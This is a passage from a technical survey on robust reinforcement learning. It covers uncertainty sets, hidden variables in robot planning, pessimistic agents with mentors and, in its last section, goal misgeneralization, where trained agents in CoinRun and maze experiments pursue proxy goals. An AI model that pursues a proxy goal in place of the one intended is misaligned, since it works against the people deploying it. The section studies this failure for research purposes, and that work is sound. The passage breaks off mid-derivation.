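Engineers can also concentrate on the states and actions that the policy visits. The version of the lemma in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* averages the model error over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model. An error in a corner of the yard that the robot never enters in the model does not affect this average. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) similarly concludes from the tight bound that improvement has to come from the way engineers train the simulator, since better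 analysis cannot reduce the loss much further.

### When the robust choice is the worse one

A set that misses the true kernel can also lead the planner to the wrong action. In the loading yard, the robust policy took the long route, with a worst-case value of 4.37, because that route had a radius of only 0.005. Suppose the engineers based that radius only on summer tests. In winter, ice on an exposed ramp raises the true fall probability to 0.08, and the long route is worth 0.92 × 5 − 0.08 × 100 = −3.4.

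If the narrow route is under a roof and its fall probability is still 0.02, the ordinary planner, which chooses that route, earns 7.8. The narrow route earns 2.3 even at 0.07, the worst fall probability in its uncertainty set. Either taking the narrow route or leaving the robot parked would have been better than following the robust policy.

The example is artificial, since ice often affects both routes, but the mechanism is general. A small radius raises an action's worst-case value, so if engineers are overconfident about one action and cautious about the rest, the robust policy will tend to choose the one they are overconfident about. Errors in the uncertainty set are therefore more likely to affect the actions the robot takes than those it avoids. Ordinary planning has a similar weakness, because it favours actions whose expected return the model overestimates. Robust planning reduces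 that problem when the radii reflect the real uncertainty, but it makes the choice of action depend on the radii. Reviewers should therefore check the evidence for small radii most carefully.

### Training against the wrong changes

Some experiments suggest that protecting a policy against one set of changes can weaken it against others. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, compared policies for Atari video games, in which the agent sees the screen as an array of pixels. Some policies came from ordinary training and others from SA-DDQN (2020) and RADIAL (2021). Both methods train the agent to keep preferring the same action when an adversary alters the pixel values within a small bound.

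Korkmaz then altered the screen in ways that were not designed to attack a particular policy. These included changes to brightness and contrast, blur, compression artefacts, rotation by a few degrees and a shift of one or two pixels. Each result comes from 10 runs. Loss is measured on a scale where 0 means no loss of score and 1 means a fall to the lowest fixed score for the game. When Korkmaz raised the brightness setting by between 3.1 and 20, the loss was close to 1 for the adversarially trained policy and negligible for the ordinary one. The ordinary policy also lost less over a wide range of contrast, rotation and compression artefact settings.

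Korkmaz's explanation is that adversarial changes mostly add fine detail to the image, whereas changes in brightness affect its broad features. Training against adversarial changes may leave the policy more vulnerable to changes in brightness.

A further comparison, at fixed settings in two of the games, supports this less clearly. Almost every policy collapsed, however it had been trained, with losses of at least 0.88 in 34 of 36 cases. In the clearest exception, on blurred images of the game BankHeist, the adversarially trained SA-DDQN policy lost 0.003 and the ordinary policy lost 0.983. Korkmaz took these settings from an earlier test in which they had already ruined the ordinary policies, so the comparison could hardly show other policies doing worse.

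These methods protect the agent against changes in its observations, and the game's transition kernel stayed the same throughout. The experiments therefore give a reason to test whether planning over a set of kernels makes a policy more fragile outside the set, but they don't show that it does. The software library *RobustRLlib* measures each method both on the shift it is meant to address and on a common set of shifts.

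### Separating sampling error from mismatch

If the set may miss the true kernel, engineers need to know whether more data would help. *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (Ramani, 2026) proves a bound that separates the two sources of error. In its model, the next state depends on the current state, the action and a random disturbance, such as a gust of wind. The engineers know the equations that determine the next state but not the distribution of the disturbance. They draw independent samples from one distribution, μ, build an uncertainty set of radius ρ around the samples, and deploy the robust policy where the disturbance follows another distribution, μ′.

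The bound concerns regret, the shortfall of a policy's return from the best return achievable in the same environment. With at least the probability that the set contains μ,

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}\Big[\,2\psi(\rho)+\beta(\mu',\mu)\Big]$$

Here β is a distance between distributions, ψ converts the radius into that distance, and Δ depends on the size of the costs and on how smoothly the costs and the next state vary. Ramani calls the first part the statistical error. More samples let engineers use a smaller radius, which shrinks this part towards zero. The second part is the mismatch between the two distributions, and more data from μ does not reduce it.

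Enlarging the radius doesn't reduce the mismatch term either, and it increases the first term. A larger set may still be worthwhile, because once it contains μ′, the robust value is again a valid lower bound. The engineers then have a guarantee against bad outcomes, but no guarantee that the policy is close to optimal.

The bound is more useful for deciding where to focus effort than for certifying a robot. With costs of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, Δ is at least 10,000, so the factor in front of the brackets is at least a million. Regret cannot exceed 100 here, so the bound improves on that limit only if the mismatch is below 0.0001, on a scale that runs up to 2.

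Its assumptions also exclude some of the most dangerous systems. The equations must be the same in both environments, and for γ = 0.99 a small difference between two states must not grow by more than about 1 percent per step. A pendulum balanced upright can violate the second condition, because a slight tilt grows quickly unless the controller corrects it. So can a robot at the edge of a dock, where a centimetre's difference in position determines whether it falls.

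Data from the real environment can reduce an agent's error further than simulator data can. Ramani cites a study motivated by robotics in which the agent explores the real environment and then adjusts its policy. Under further assumptions about the transition probabilities, this reduces the error below the distance between the simulator and the real environment. The study also shows that this is impossible in general without additional assumptions.

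### A guarantee that weakens gradually

An ordinary robust guarantee covers every kernel in the set but none outside it, however close. *Robust Satisficing MDPs* (Ruan, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) replaces the set with a target. The user chooses a return that would be good enough, somewhat below the best achievable under the nominal model. The planner then searches for a policy that reaches the target under the nominal model and whose shortfall grows as slowly as possible as the true kernel moves away from the nominal one. The approach comes from *Robust Satisficing* by Long, Sim and Zhou, who developed it for problems such as choosing a portfolio.

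The calculation uses planned visits, the expected discounted number of times the agent takes each action in each state. Planned visits to each state match the arrivals there under the nominal model, but may exceed them under another kernel, in which case the plan includes visits that will not happen. Ruan and colleagues require the excess at each state s to be at most k_s times the kernel's distance from the nominal kernel, for every possible kernel, and then minimize the sum of the k_s.

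This limits errors in the visits, and a limit on the return follows from it. No visit is worth more than r_max/(1−γ), and rewards are never negative, so for a target τ

$$R(\pi,P_0)\;\ge\;\tau-\frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\Big(\sum_s k_s\Big)\,\mathrm{dist}(P_0,\hat P)$$

where P̂ is the nominal model. The guarantee covers every kernel and weakens in proportion to the distance. The simulation lemma gives a similar promise for any policy at all, so the benefit lies in choosing a policy for which the loss grows slowly. The choice of distance still matters. Ruan and colleagues allow the Kullback-Leibler divergence, but under it a fall that the nominal model calls impossible is infinitely far away, and the bound is empty.

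Ruan and colleagues tested the idea on river swim, a small standard problem. They computed policies from the true kernel, altered the kernel 1,000 times and compared the returns with what each method had predicted. Adding the median difference to each prediction gives the median return:

| Method | Predicted return | Median return under altered kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planning | 58.6 | 54.2 |
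| Satisficing, target 90 percent of the nominal best | 52.7 | 53.6 |
| Satisficing, target 80 percent | 46.9 | 53.0 |
| Robust planning, radius 0.3 | 38.6 | 54.2 |
| Robust planning, radius 0.9 | 20.2 | 54.3 |

Satisficing forecast the return much more accurately, but all the policies in this test earned about the same. A robust value is a lower bound and should lie below the typical return, so its inaccuracy as a forecast isn't a serious flaw. With the 90 percent target, the median return was only 0.9 above the prediction, so a large share of returns may have fallen below it.

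Satisficing did better in another test, where the planners had only a limited sample of data. With the best settings for each method, its policies usually had higher returns on average and in the worst 10, 20 and 30 percent of cases. *Robust Bayesian Satisficing* (2023) simulated insulin dosing, with the aim of keeping blood glucose within 10 milligrams per decilitre of a target. Its algorithm did better than a worst-case method when the user had under- or overestimated the size of the shift, though knowing the shift accurately still allowed a better guarantee. Satisficing is therefore most attractive to people who know what return they need but cannot justify a radius for the uncertainty set.

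### Updating the set from new data

The uncertainty set can be updated during deployment. In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Derman, Mann and colleagues, 2019), the agent counts the transitions it sees, and after each episode it uses the counts to compute a new nominal model and centres the set on that model. The radius stays fixed because optimizing it each time would take too much computation. The agent also adds a random bonus to the value of actions whose results are still uncertain, which encourages it to explore.

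Derman and colleagues first tried this on a problem with seven states. One action always led to a reward of 0.14, and the others led to a reward of 1 with a probability that changed during the experiment, from 0.001 to 0.8, then 0.1 and finally 0.9. An agent with a fixed uncertainty set that included all these probabilities always chose the 0.14 reward. The adaptive agent took advantage of the periods when the probability was high and collected more reward than an agent that explored in the same way but made no allowance for an adversary.

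For larger problems, Derman and colleagues used a neural network version that keeps the uncertainty set fixed and only adds the exploration bonus. In one test, a simulated Mars rover had to cross a grid, with a 0.5 percent chance of failure at each step towards the goal. The robust agent without the bonus never reached the goal, because its uncertainty set included failure probabilities drawn from the whole range between 0 and 1. With the bonus, the rover usually reached it. In a pole-balancing task, they lengthened the pole from 0.75 to 1.25 during training. The agent with the bonus returned to the maximum reward, while the one without it never recovered its earlier performance. Exploration can therefore offset an overly cautious set, but they tested an updated set only on the seven-state problem.

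The more serious difficulty is that the agent must have accidents to learn about a danger, and these are harmless only in a simulator. Suppose the set for the long route is estimated from 1,000 runs with one fall and has a total variation radius of 0.05. If ice raises the true fall probability to 0.08, the set contains the true kernel again once the estimated probability reaches 0.03. That takes about 580 more runs, including about 46 falls. With a radius of 0.005, it takes about 14,800 more runs and nearly 1,200 falls.

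Discarding old data speeds up updating. If the engineers use only the last 100 runs, a radius of 0.05 is enough after about 37 icy runs and 3 falls. But Hoeffding's inequality gives a half-width of about 0.14 for 100 runs, so a radius of 0.05 no longer covers the sampling error. Updating therefore suits conditions that change slowly and produce harmless warning signs, such as wheels that slip a little more each week, but it offers little protection when the first sign of danger is an accident.

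### Pessimism about events without precedent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses dangers that have never occurred and that nobody has described. Cohen and Hutter object that the usual robust methods assume approximate knowledge of the transition probabilities in every state, which an agent could gain from experience only by visiting every failure state it is supposed to avoid. This objection applies to uncertainty sets built from data alone. Engineers can also include a danger that isn't in the data, such as a fall from a dock, because they understand what a dock is, but only if they think of it.

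Cohen and Hutter's agent starts with a countable collection of world models, such as all those that a computer program can describe in a certain technical sense. Each model predicts observations and rewards from the entire history, so the agent needs no Markov assumption. The agent gives each model a prior probability and updates it as evidence comes in. Before each action, it selects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95 percent. It then follows the policy with the best worst-case value over those models.

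Such an agent would be reluctant to try anything new, so it has a mentor, who may be a human or a policy known to be safe. At each step, the agent samples one world model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and uses them to estimate the value the mentor would achieve. It lets the mentor act if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

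The main safety result says that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before. Suppose the robot has never driven out of the yard onto the public road. Alongside the true model, the collection contains a twin that agrees with it until the robot enters the road and gives no reward ever after. As long as the robot stays in the yard, both models predict every observation equally well, so the evidence can never count against the twin alone. If β is high enough, the twin stays among the models the agent considers, and the worst-case value of entering the road is zero. The agent then chooses something else or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent ever causes the event first is at most

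$$\frac{1-\beta}{w}$$

where w is the prior probability of the twin. The argument works for any event that a program can recognize within the computing limits of the models. The designers don't have to name the event, which is what a Kullback-Leibler set around a faulty simulator cannot offer.

The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. If the twin has a prior probability of one in a million, keeping the risk below 1 percent requires a β of 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor can act alone at first, which gives the true model and its twins more weight before the agent takes over.

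The protection against an event also ends once that event has happened. The robots in the yard have already fallen 20 times, so the theorem doesn't rule out another fall, although the agent can learn from those falls in the usual way. The mentor, too, may cause a disaster, so the designers have to trust it. And the agent avoids unprecedented good events as firmly as bad ones, so it won't try a safer new route unless the mentor takes it first.

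The result still depends on the assumption that the set, here a collection of models, contains the true environment. This is easy to accept if the collection includes every computable model, but then nobody can carry out the calculations. If engineers use a collection small enough for a real computer, they again have to ask what they left out.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking for help falls towards zero. They give no time by which either happens, so someone who deployed the agent could not say how long the mentor would have to stay available. In a world where some mistakes are irreversible, no agent can have a general bound on its regret, because it cannot safely find out which actions lead to those mistakes. Cohen and Hutter present the agent as an ideal that practical methods might approximate,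 and offer no tractable algorithm for a powerful version.

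## Checking whether the state description leaves out something that matters

All the kernels in an uncertainty set share the same states. The adversary can change how likely each next state is, but it can't add anything to the agent's description of its situation. If that description leaves out a variable that affects what happens next, a larger radius makes the planner more cautious everywhere but doesn't help the agent tell a dangerous situation from a safe one.

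### Wet days in the loading yard

On the narrow route through the loading yard, the reward is 10 for a delivery and −100 for a fall, and the robot fell in 2 percent of the recorded runs. Suppose the robot never falls on dry days, which are nine in ten, and falls in 20 percent of its runs on wet days. The average is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, which matches the recorded rate, but no day has a fall probability of 0.02.

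The narrow route is worth 10 on a dry day and 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 on a wet one. Its robust value with a radius of 0.05 is 2.3. Over a year of normal weather the robot averages 7.8 per delivery, so the guarantee holds. It would still hold if 35 percent of days were wet, because the average fall probability would then be 0.07, the highest in the set. But if someone hires the robot for one rainy week, it averages −12 per delivery. The robust value is a lower bound on the average over days, so it doesn't protect someone who uses the robot only on wet days.

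A radius of 0.18 would bring the narrow route's wet-day fall probability into the set. The route's robust value then drops to −12, and the robust policy avoids it every day, although it is safe on nine days in ten. Suppose the long route is also dangerous only in the rain, with a fall probability of 0.01 on wet days, which matches its recorded average of 0.001. Its expected return is 5 on dry days and 3.95 on wet ones, so a robot that always takes it averages 4.9. A robot that could sense rain would take the narrow route on dry days and the long one on wet days. It would average 9.4, and its expected return would be at least 3.95 on any day. No radius produces this policy, because a policy chooses an action for each state and the states don't include rain.

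### Looking for a missing variable

Leaving something out of the state is often harmless. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) shows that, roughly speaking, an agent can merge many situations into one state whenever the values and the best actions depend only on the merged state, even if the merged process doesn't satisfy the Markov assumption. For example, the robot's next position may depend on which of two charging points is free. If the two are equally good, the state can omit this fact because it changes neither the value nor the best action. Rain changes both, so the state should include it.

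Engineers can look for a missing variable by checking in their logs whether earlier events help predict the next state, even after accounting for the current state and action. Suppose the 1,000 recorded runs took place over 100 days, ten a day. If each run had an independent 2 percent chance of a fall, at least one fall would occur on about 18 of those days. If only the ten wet days were dangerous, the falls would all occur on about nine days. After one fall, the chance of another on the next run that day would be 20 percent, ten times the average.

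This check finds a variable only if it changed while the engineers were collecting data and the change lasted long enough to affect more than one run. If all 1,000 runs took place in a dry summer, the log contains no evidence about the effect of rain.

### When the guarantee survives a hidden variable

A strong reply to the example of the wet days is to plan against an adversary with a memory, which may choose each next-state distribution based on everything that has happened so far. In *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2023) point out that a hidden variable makes the dynamics appear to depend on history. They recommend this kind of planning as a safeguard for cases where the agent sees only part of the true state or the designers specified the state wrongly.

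Grand-Clément proves that when an uncertainty set is rectangular by state and action, an adversary with a memory can do no more damage to a robust policy than the worst fixed kernel in the set. Guarding against such an adversary therefore doesn't lower the robust value, which is already a lower bound on the policy's value in many environments with hidden variables.

The proof follows a run step by step. Let v(s) be the robust value of the policy when it starts in state s. By definition, v(s) is at most the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, for every next-state distribution in the set. Suppose that the real distribution at time t, given the whole history h_t, also lies in the set for the current state and action. Then

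$$v(s_t)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_t+\gamma\,v(s_{t+1})\,\middle|\,h_t\right]$$

Applying this at the first step, then the second, and so on for n steps gives

$$v(s_0)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\cdots+\gamma^{n-1}r_{n-1}\right]+\gamma^{n}\,\mathbb{E}\left[v(s_n)\right]$$

The last term shrinks to zero as n grows, which leaves the expected return on the right. The argument uses only the fact that each distribution lies in the set, so it still holds if the distribution depends on the past.

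This reply works only if the next-state distribution, given any history, lies in the uncertainty set for the current state and action, and if the reward depends only on things in the state description.

Engineers can check the first condition by calculating the next-state distribution for each value of the hidden variable. If the set contains all of these, it also contains every distribution that a history can produce, because total variation and Kullback-Leibler sets contain all weighted averages of their members. In the yard, this requires a radius of 0.18, which rules out the narrow route. A much smaller radius is enough if the hidden variable changes so quickly that past observations don't help predict it. For example, if a puddle lay on the narrow route in one run out of ten, independently of earlier runs, the fall probability would be 0.02 on every run.

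Rain usually lasts longer than one run. The fall probability is 0.02 at the start of a day and drops to 0.016 after one safe run. After a fall it rises to 0.2, because falls happen only in the rain. That is far outside a set with a radius of 0.05, so the first condition fails.

In the yard, the average over all days still exceeds the robust value because the returns of separate deliveries add up. In other tasks, a lasting hidden variable can push even the average below the robust value. Suppose the robot opens a gate by radio and may try five times. First attempts succeed nine times in ten, so the engineers give each attempt a success probability of 0.9, with a radius of 0.05. Under every kernel in the set, the chance that all five attempts fail is at most 0.15⁵, or about 1 in 13,000. But if the failures come from a flat battery in the gate's receiver, a gate that doesn't respond to the first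 attempt won't respond to the next four either, so the real chance is 1 in 10.

The second condition fails if rain ruins the parcels. The robot reaches the same next state, "delivered", and the model records a reward of 10, but the customer sends the parcel back. A larger radius doesn't help, since it changes only the probabilities of next states.

The result also depends on rectangularity. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states and a reward of 1 whenever the agent stays in the same state. One kernel always sends the agent to the first state, another always sends it to the second, and the set contains every mixture of the two. With γ = 0.9, the return is at least 4.99 if the adversary must keep to one mixture. If the adversary can switch between kernels, it moves the agent to the other state at every step and the return is 0. The pessimism that Mannor and colleagues criticize in rectangular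 sets therefore also protects against hidden variables that change during a run.

Wang and colleagues give an example where the hidden variable is what the agent's competitors have learned. An agent learns to bid in advertising auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid, and its owners then deploy it in auctions where the winner pays its own bid. Competitors may adjust to the agent's past bids, which would make the dynamics depend on history. Modelling how competitors learn may be too complicated, so Wang and colleagues propose robust planning as a practical approximation. It protects the agent only as far as the competitors' reactions stay within the uncertainty set.

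Another drawback of this protection is that the robust policy doesn't use what a fall reveals about the weather. Grand-Clément proves that an agent facing an adversary with a memory gains nothing from having a memory of its own, because what it learned may no longer be true. In a real yard, though, a robot that has just fallen on the narrow route should take the long one for the rest of the day.

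### Correlations with a hidden cause

A policy can also fail because a hidden variable creates a correlation between two variables that the state does record. In *Seeing is not Believing*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023) describe a self-driving car that observes scene brightness and traffic density. Traffic is heavy by day and sparse at night because of when people travel, so neither variable causes the other. During training, the car may learn to treat darkness as a sign of an empty road. When a special event fills the roads at night, a policy that relies on this correlation can fail badly.

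According to Ding and colleagues, ordinary uncertainty sets handle such a change poorly. A small set allows only slight changes to the observed variables, so it excludes a dark, crowded road. A set large enough to include that road also includes many situations that cannot occur, which makes the policy too cautious.

They propose a state-confounded Markov decision process, in which the environment draws a hidden variable c_t from a fixed distribution at each step t. It then draws each component of the next state from a distribution that depends on the current state, the action and c_t.

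The agent never sees c_t, and the reward doesn't depend on it. Because the same c_t affects all the components, a change in its distribution changes them together, for example by making dark, crowded roads more common. In the robust version of the model, the uncertainty set contains distributions of c_t, and the planner looks for the policy that does best under the worst of those distributions.

The model draws a new c_t at every step, so it doesn't describe a hidden condition that lasts, such as a rainy day. It is also meant to produce a different kind of policy. A good driving policy should respond to the traffic and ignore whatever usually links traffic to brightness, whereas the robot in the yard needs to detect whether it is raining.

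Ding and colleagues prove that a standard robust policy can do much worse than one that is robust to the hidden variable. Their theorem assumes a horizon of T ≥ 2 steps, rewards between 0 and 1, a hidden variable with two values, and total variation as the distance, with a radius above ½ for the hidden variable's distribution. In some such problems, the standard robust policy's worst-case return over the distributions of the hidden variable is at least T/8 lower than the other policy's, whatever radius the standard policy uses.

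The proof uses a simple problem in which the agent starts in a state with a reward of 1, chooses left or right once, and then stays in the resulting state until the end. When the hidden variable is 0, which it always is in the nominal model, going left keeps the reward and going right loses it. When the variable is 1, the effects are reversed. A standard set lets the adversary worsen the outcome of each action separately, so the planner never has a reason to go right. For any radius below 1, the robust policy is to go left. At a radius of 1, every policy has the same worst case, and the proof assumes that the planner still picks left.

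If the hidden variable is 1 three quarters of the time, going left keeps the reward in a quarter of runs, while choosing at random keeps it in half, whatever the variable's value. Over 101 steps, the expected return is 26 for going left and 51 for choosing at random. As written, the proof needs a radius of at least ¾, because it raises the probability that the variable is 1 from 0 to ¾. If the variable is already 1 a quarter of the time in the nominal model, the same argument works for every radius above ½, although the standard policies then tie at every radius from ¾ upwards.

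The theorem shows that the standard policy loses return, but the policy's guarantee can still hold. A standard set with a radius of ¾ contains the changed kernel, and its robust value of about 1.3 is a correct lower bound on the actual return of 26. The policy does badly because the set lets the two actions vary independently, although any change that makes one worse makes the other better. An s-rectangular set can link the actions, as in Grand-Clément's example of the two doors. The lost return is therefore an argument against letting the adversary choose separately for each action, and robust planning with linked actions would avoid it.

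### What the driving and manipulation experiments found

An algorithm cannot vary a hidden variable, so Ding and colleagues used an approximation. Their algorithm takes a recorded state and replaces one component with the value from another recorded state that differs greatly in that component but is otherwise similar. For example, it might give a crowded daytime road the brightness of night. A learned model then predicts the next state and reward, and the agent trains on a mixture of real and altered data.

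They built eight simulated tasks, four in driving and four with a robot arm. In each task, they changed a correlation between two things after training and before testing. In half of the tasks, the correlation was between something relevant to the task and something irrelevant. In the other half, it was between two relevant things, such as the positions of a door and its handle. The table gives the return after the change, scaled so that ordinary training scores 1 before the change. The middle column is for agents trained with Gaussian noise added to their states.

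| Task | Correlated features | Ordinary training | Training with noise | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | One irrelevant | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| CarType | One irrelevant | 0.63 | 0.53 | 1.03 |
| Lift | One irrelevant | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| Wipe | One irrelevant | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| Behavior | Both relevant | 0.13 | 0.16 | 1.02 |
| Crossing | Both relevant | 0.81 | 0.47 | 1.04 |
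| Stack | Both relevant | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| Door | Both relevant | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The new method had a higher return than all seven alternatives on every task, and in the unchanged environments its return was at most 8 percent lower than that of ordinary training. After the change, training with noise averaged 0.31, compared with 0.40 for ordinary training, so protection against small random disturbances did not help with this kind of shift and may have lowered returns.

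Both parts of the method contributed. On the Behavior task, the return fell from 1.02 to 0.66 without the swapped values and to 0.41 without the learned model. But swapping values can also break real causal relationships. When Ding and colleagues altered more than 80 percent of the data, the agent did badly both before and after the distribution shift. The method also protected against large random noise no better than ordinary training did, scoring about the same (0.44) on the Lift task with strong noise.

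These results support the theorem only indirectly. The alternatives that Ding and colleagues label robust Markov decision processes add noise to the agent's states, and none applies the robust Bellman update to a set of kernels. All the tasks were simulated, and their states had few components. The same team designed the tasks and the method.

*BECAUSE* (2024) argues that the state-confounded model covers only part of the possible confounding, and adds hidden variables that affect both the state and the recorded action. Suppose human operators drove the robot during data collection and avoided the narrow route in the rain. The log would contain no falls on that route, so the nominal model would give it a fall probability of 0, although a robot that used it every day would fall in 2 percent of its runs.

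### Four repairs

Engineers who suspect a hidden variable can add it to the state, put the uncertainty on the variable itself, treat its values as merged states, or plan under partial observation. The table applies each option to the wet and dry days in the yard. The second and third rows allow any share of wet days, and the last assumes that the robot can partly infer the weather from wheel slip.

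| Repair | What engineers must know in advance | Average return in normal weather | Return on wet days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, narrow route every day | Nothing more | 7.8 | −12 |
| Uncertainty on the weather | How rain affects each route, and how common it could be | 4.9 | 3.95 |
| Wet and dry as merged states | Which recorded runs were wet | 4.9 | 3.95 |
| Rain added to the state | That rain matters, and how to sense it during deployment | 9.4 | 3.95 |
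| Partial observation | Every hidden state, how they change, and what the robot observes in each | 8.9 | 0.8 |

Adding rain to the state gives the best results, but the robot then needs a rain sensor and the engineers need enough data from each kind of weather. Their 1,000 runs include only about 100 wet ones. If the robot fell in 20 of those, an exact 95 percent interval for the wet-day fall probability runs from about 0.13 to 0.29. The interval is wide, but even at its lower end the narrow route loses about 4 per delivery, so the engineers know enough to avoid it in the rain.

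In a simulator, engineers can also vary the weather independently of everything else. Ding and colleagues compare this form of domain randomization to a randomized controlled trial, but note that it is usually impossible on real systems and that it is hard to decide which of many variables to randomize.

If the robot cannot sense rain, the engineers can treat how often it rains as the uncertain quantity. If a share q of days are wet, the narrow route is worth 10 − 22q and the long route 5 − 1.05q, so the narrow route is better if fewer than about 24 percent of days are wet. A site manager can compare that figure with weather records. Li and colleagues apply the same idea to their drone by defining the radius of the uncertainty set in terms of the wind.

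The engineers must know how rain affects each route, though they don't need a sensor during deployment. The swapping algorithm of Ding and colleagues doesn't require anyone to identify the hidden variable, but it only breaks up correlations between recorded components of the state, so it wouldn't help with rain that no component reflects.

The third repair comes from research on problems with too many states to solve directly. Planners often merge similar states and assign fixed weights to the original states within each merged state. The right weights depend on how often the policy visits each original state, which is unknown before planning. Petrik and Subramanian (2014), in *RAAM*, let an adversary choose the weights. A parameter ω limits how far the adversary's weights may be from the given ones. At ω = 0 the adversary must use the given weights, and at ω = 2 it may put all the weight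 on the worst original state.

Petrik and Subramanian prove that the robust return is a lower bound on the true return if the set includes the true weights, which is always the case at ω = 2. They also bound how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best policy that takes the same action throughout each merged state. Let ε be the smallest error possible when a single number per merged state has to represent the optimal values. The shortfall is at most

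$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\quad\text{with an adversary, and}\quad\frac{4\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\quad\text{with fixed weights}$$

For γ = 0.99, the two bounds are 200ε and 39,600ε. Neither bound includes the return an agent loses because it cannot tell the merged states apart. In the yard, merging wet and dry days lowers the best possible average from 9.4 to 7.8, and the robust policy's caution lowers the average further, to 4.9.

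In one test, the researchers balanced a simulated pendulum using 1,600 merged states, each containing about nine original ones. They added a bonus for tilting that only a poor policy could collect. As the bonus grew, the robust method's return was more stable than ordinary merging's, and each update took 8.8 milliseconds, compared with 8.7 for ordinary merging. The method requires a rule that assigns original states to merged ones, and data that record the original state of every transition. For the yard, a rain gauge next to the dock during data collection would be enough, even if the deployed robot can't read it.

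The fourth repair lets the robot infer the weather from what it observes. Suppose its wheels slip as it leaves the charger on 80 percent of wet days and 5 percent of dry ones. If they slip, the probability of rain is 64 percent and the robot should take the long route. If they don't, the probability of rain is about 2 percent and the narrow route is better. This policy's average return is 8.9. On wet days the average is only 0.8, because on a fifth of them the wheels don't slip and the robot takes the narrow route.

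A robust partially observable Markov decision process extends this model to allow for errors in the transition probabilities, but it requires much more information. *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) assumes a complete list of states, a rule that gives the agent's observation in each state, and an uncertainty set for every state and action. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) makes similar assumptions for agents that maximize reward.

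The calculations are also much harder when the agent sees only part of the state. Latha and colleagues consider whether an agent can avoid bad states forever with at least a given probability. An algorithm can always find the answer if the agent sees the full state, but with partial observation the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. If the agent must avoid bad states with certainty, the problem takes linear time with full observation but can take exponential time with partial observation.

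Small problems such as the yard remain easy. For larger ones, engineers can train a policy with memory, which may learn to infer the hidden variable. In the puck-pushing experiment of Peng and colleagues, a policy with memory succeeded more often on the real arm than one without. But it lacked the lower bound on return that robust planning was supposed to provide.

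## Checking which goal the trained policy pursues

A trained agent can pursue the wrong goal even when the uncertainty set contains the true kernel and the state description includes every relevant variable. For example, the hospital robot kept driving to the end of the corridor after the pharmacy had moved.

A policy pursues a goal, in the sense used here, if one can predict its actions in new situations by assuming that it chooses them to reach that goal. The network doesn't have to contain anything that resembles a plan.

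### What the coin experiments measured

The agents that ran past their coins were playing CoinRun, a video game that generates a new level for each run. The agent starts on the left and must avoid enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 for reaching a coin, which ends the run. Langosco and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of levels, to see how much variety in training would prevent them from running past it. Placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of levels greatly improved the results, and larger shares helped further.

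They also calculated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin, because an agent that ignores coins still bumps into some of them. Even the agents that had never seen a randomly placed coin missed it less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so these agents had not ignored it entirely.

In another experiment, researchers trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained mice with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner. Performance improved as the region grew, but the mice kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Varying a goal's position slightly during training may therefore not be enough, just as an uncertainty set with a small radius may leave out the real dynamics.

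The goal an agent will learn is hard to predict. In a third maze, the researchers trained agents to reach a yellow diagonal line and then offered them a yellow gem and a red line. Although training had given the agents no reason to prefer colour to shape, they went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials.

To separate this failure from a loss of skill, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an observed run τ. Either a policy that pursues some reward function r produced it, or an arbitrary policy d did. The policy misgeneralizes if its return in the new environment is low and, on average over its runs,

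$$\sum_r p(\tau\mid r)\,\eta(r)\;>\;\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

where η is the prior probability of each reward function or policy. An agent that dodges every enemy on its way to the wrong place meets the condition, because few arbitrary policies would do that. One that falls into the first pit probably doesn't. Engineers can rarely calculate these sums for a neural network, but they can apply the same reasoning by scoring a policy on the intended goal and on a suspected proxy goal, and comparing both scores with chance.

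Inferring the policy's goal from the network's value estimates is less reliable. In the CoinRun agents, the component that chose actions and the component that estimated future reward had learned different proxy goals.

### When the uncertainty set cannot separate two goals

The reward in CoinRun was correct because the agent received it only for getting the coin, in both training and the test. A misspecified reward, by contrast, encourages behaviour the designers don't want. If the hospital robot has a correct reward but delivers to the wrong place, its return falls, so engineers can find the failure by moving the pharmacy and measuring return. But if the reward omits the danger of driving fast past patients, no test that uses the same reward will reveal that danger.

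Goal misgeneralization is also a failure of learned policies in particular. The robust Bellman update uses the given reward to calculate an action for every state in its table. If the table includes states where the pharmacy is in the side wing, the update sends the robot there, even if the robot has never been in those states. If the table omits those states, the planner has no action for them. A neural network outputs an action in any state, and in unfamiliar states the action depends on how the network extrapolates.

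Robust training does nothing to correct this extrapolation if the goals agree throughout the uncertainty set. Let R(π,P) be the expected return for the intended goal and R̃(π,P) the expected return for the proxy goal. Suppose that the two are equal for every policy π and every kernel P in the set 𝒫. Then, for every policy,

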